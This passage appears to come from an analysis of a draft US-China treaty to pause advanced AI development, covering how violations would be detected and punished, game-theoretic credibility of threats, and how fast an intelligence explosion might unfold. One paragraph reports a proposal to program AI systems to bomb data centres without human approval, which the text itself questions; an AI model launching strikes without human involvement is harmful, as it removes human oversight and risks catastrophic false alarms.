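The plan also depends on Canada and Mongolia. One critic whom TheZvi quotes doesn't believe Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if they were put there because Canada is a soft target for the United States. TheZvi doesn't think getting Canada to agree would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked.

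### After a violation

The draft treaty presumes that unauthorised AI work above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. If American inspectors found a Chinese training run that broke the limit, China could not defend it by saying that it was meant to help cure cancer. Arguments of this kind about the purpose of research have badly weakened the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that discovers an unauthorised run above the limits on its own territory must stop it and report it.

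If a government won't stop, the treaty provides for a dispute process and then for "protective actions". Diplomacy and sanctions come first, after which other countries may disrupt the project. Because the chips would already be in known facilities under the treaty, those countries would know where to strike. According to the draft, they could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

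The draft is less clear about who would decide whether a country had broken the pause. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and it can decide to act only if both members agree, including the accused. If the rules work as written, China could block a finding against itself, as Russia can in the Security Council. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting separate American and Chinese verification, so in practice each government would judge the other on evidence from its own agencies.

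That could work between two powers strong enough to act alone, but they would have to act quickly. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it didn't leave the treaty until 2019. In Gan's main example, the longest window is 12 months, and a two-month delay in responding makes the agreement end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

Under Plan A there might be even less time. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year with the compute available at the time of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so it might be over before a president had heard the evidence.

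Davidson worries most that a government would see a violation, be able to respond and still do nothing. Suppose the United States cheats. If China destroys the American data centres, it loses its own as well. Both countries would be left with the chips they had kept in storage since before the deal, and the American advantage in those is ten to one, compared with less than two to one while the data centres are intact. Punishing the United States would therefore leave China further behind. To stop the United States from rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy.

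As a possible fix, he suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat believable, but one false alarm could destroy much of both economies. It would also break the understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

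Gan's punishment is milder, since the wronged country only resumes its own development. The threat is credible only if that country would rather resume than wait. In the main example it would, because resuming is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those of the Plan A scenario, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and the leading country would rather let the other cheat than resume development itself. Monitoring then can't deter cheating, however thorough it is, because discovery has no consequences. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the example's monitoring costs, cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4.

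Whether a government would punish cheating by destroying the data centres or by resuming the race depends on how much it fears uncontrolled AI. If it is terrified, it might destroy the data centres but would not resume the race. If it is only moderately worried, it would resume the race but would not wreck its own economy to stop one. A rival considering cheating has to guess how worried the other government is, and an American election could change that level of worry.

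A government that found an unexplained group of chips could respond with limited penalties, such as extra inspections, a temporary shutdown of one site or a suspension of trade, and reverse them if the suspicion proved wrong. These penalties would suit doubtful cases, which are likely to be the most common. They would do little against a breakout already under way, so the two governments would still have to agree beforehand what evidence would justify a drastic response and who could order it without the consent of the accused.
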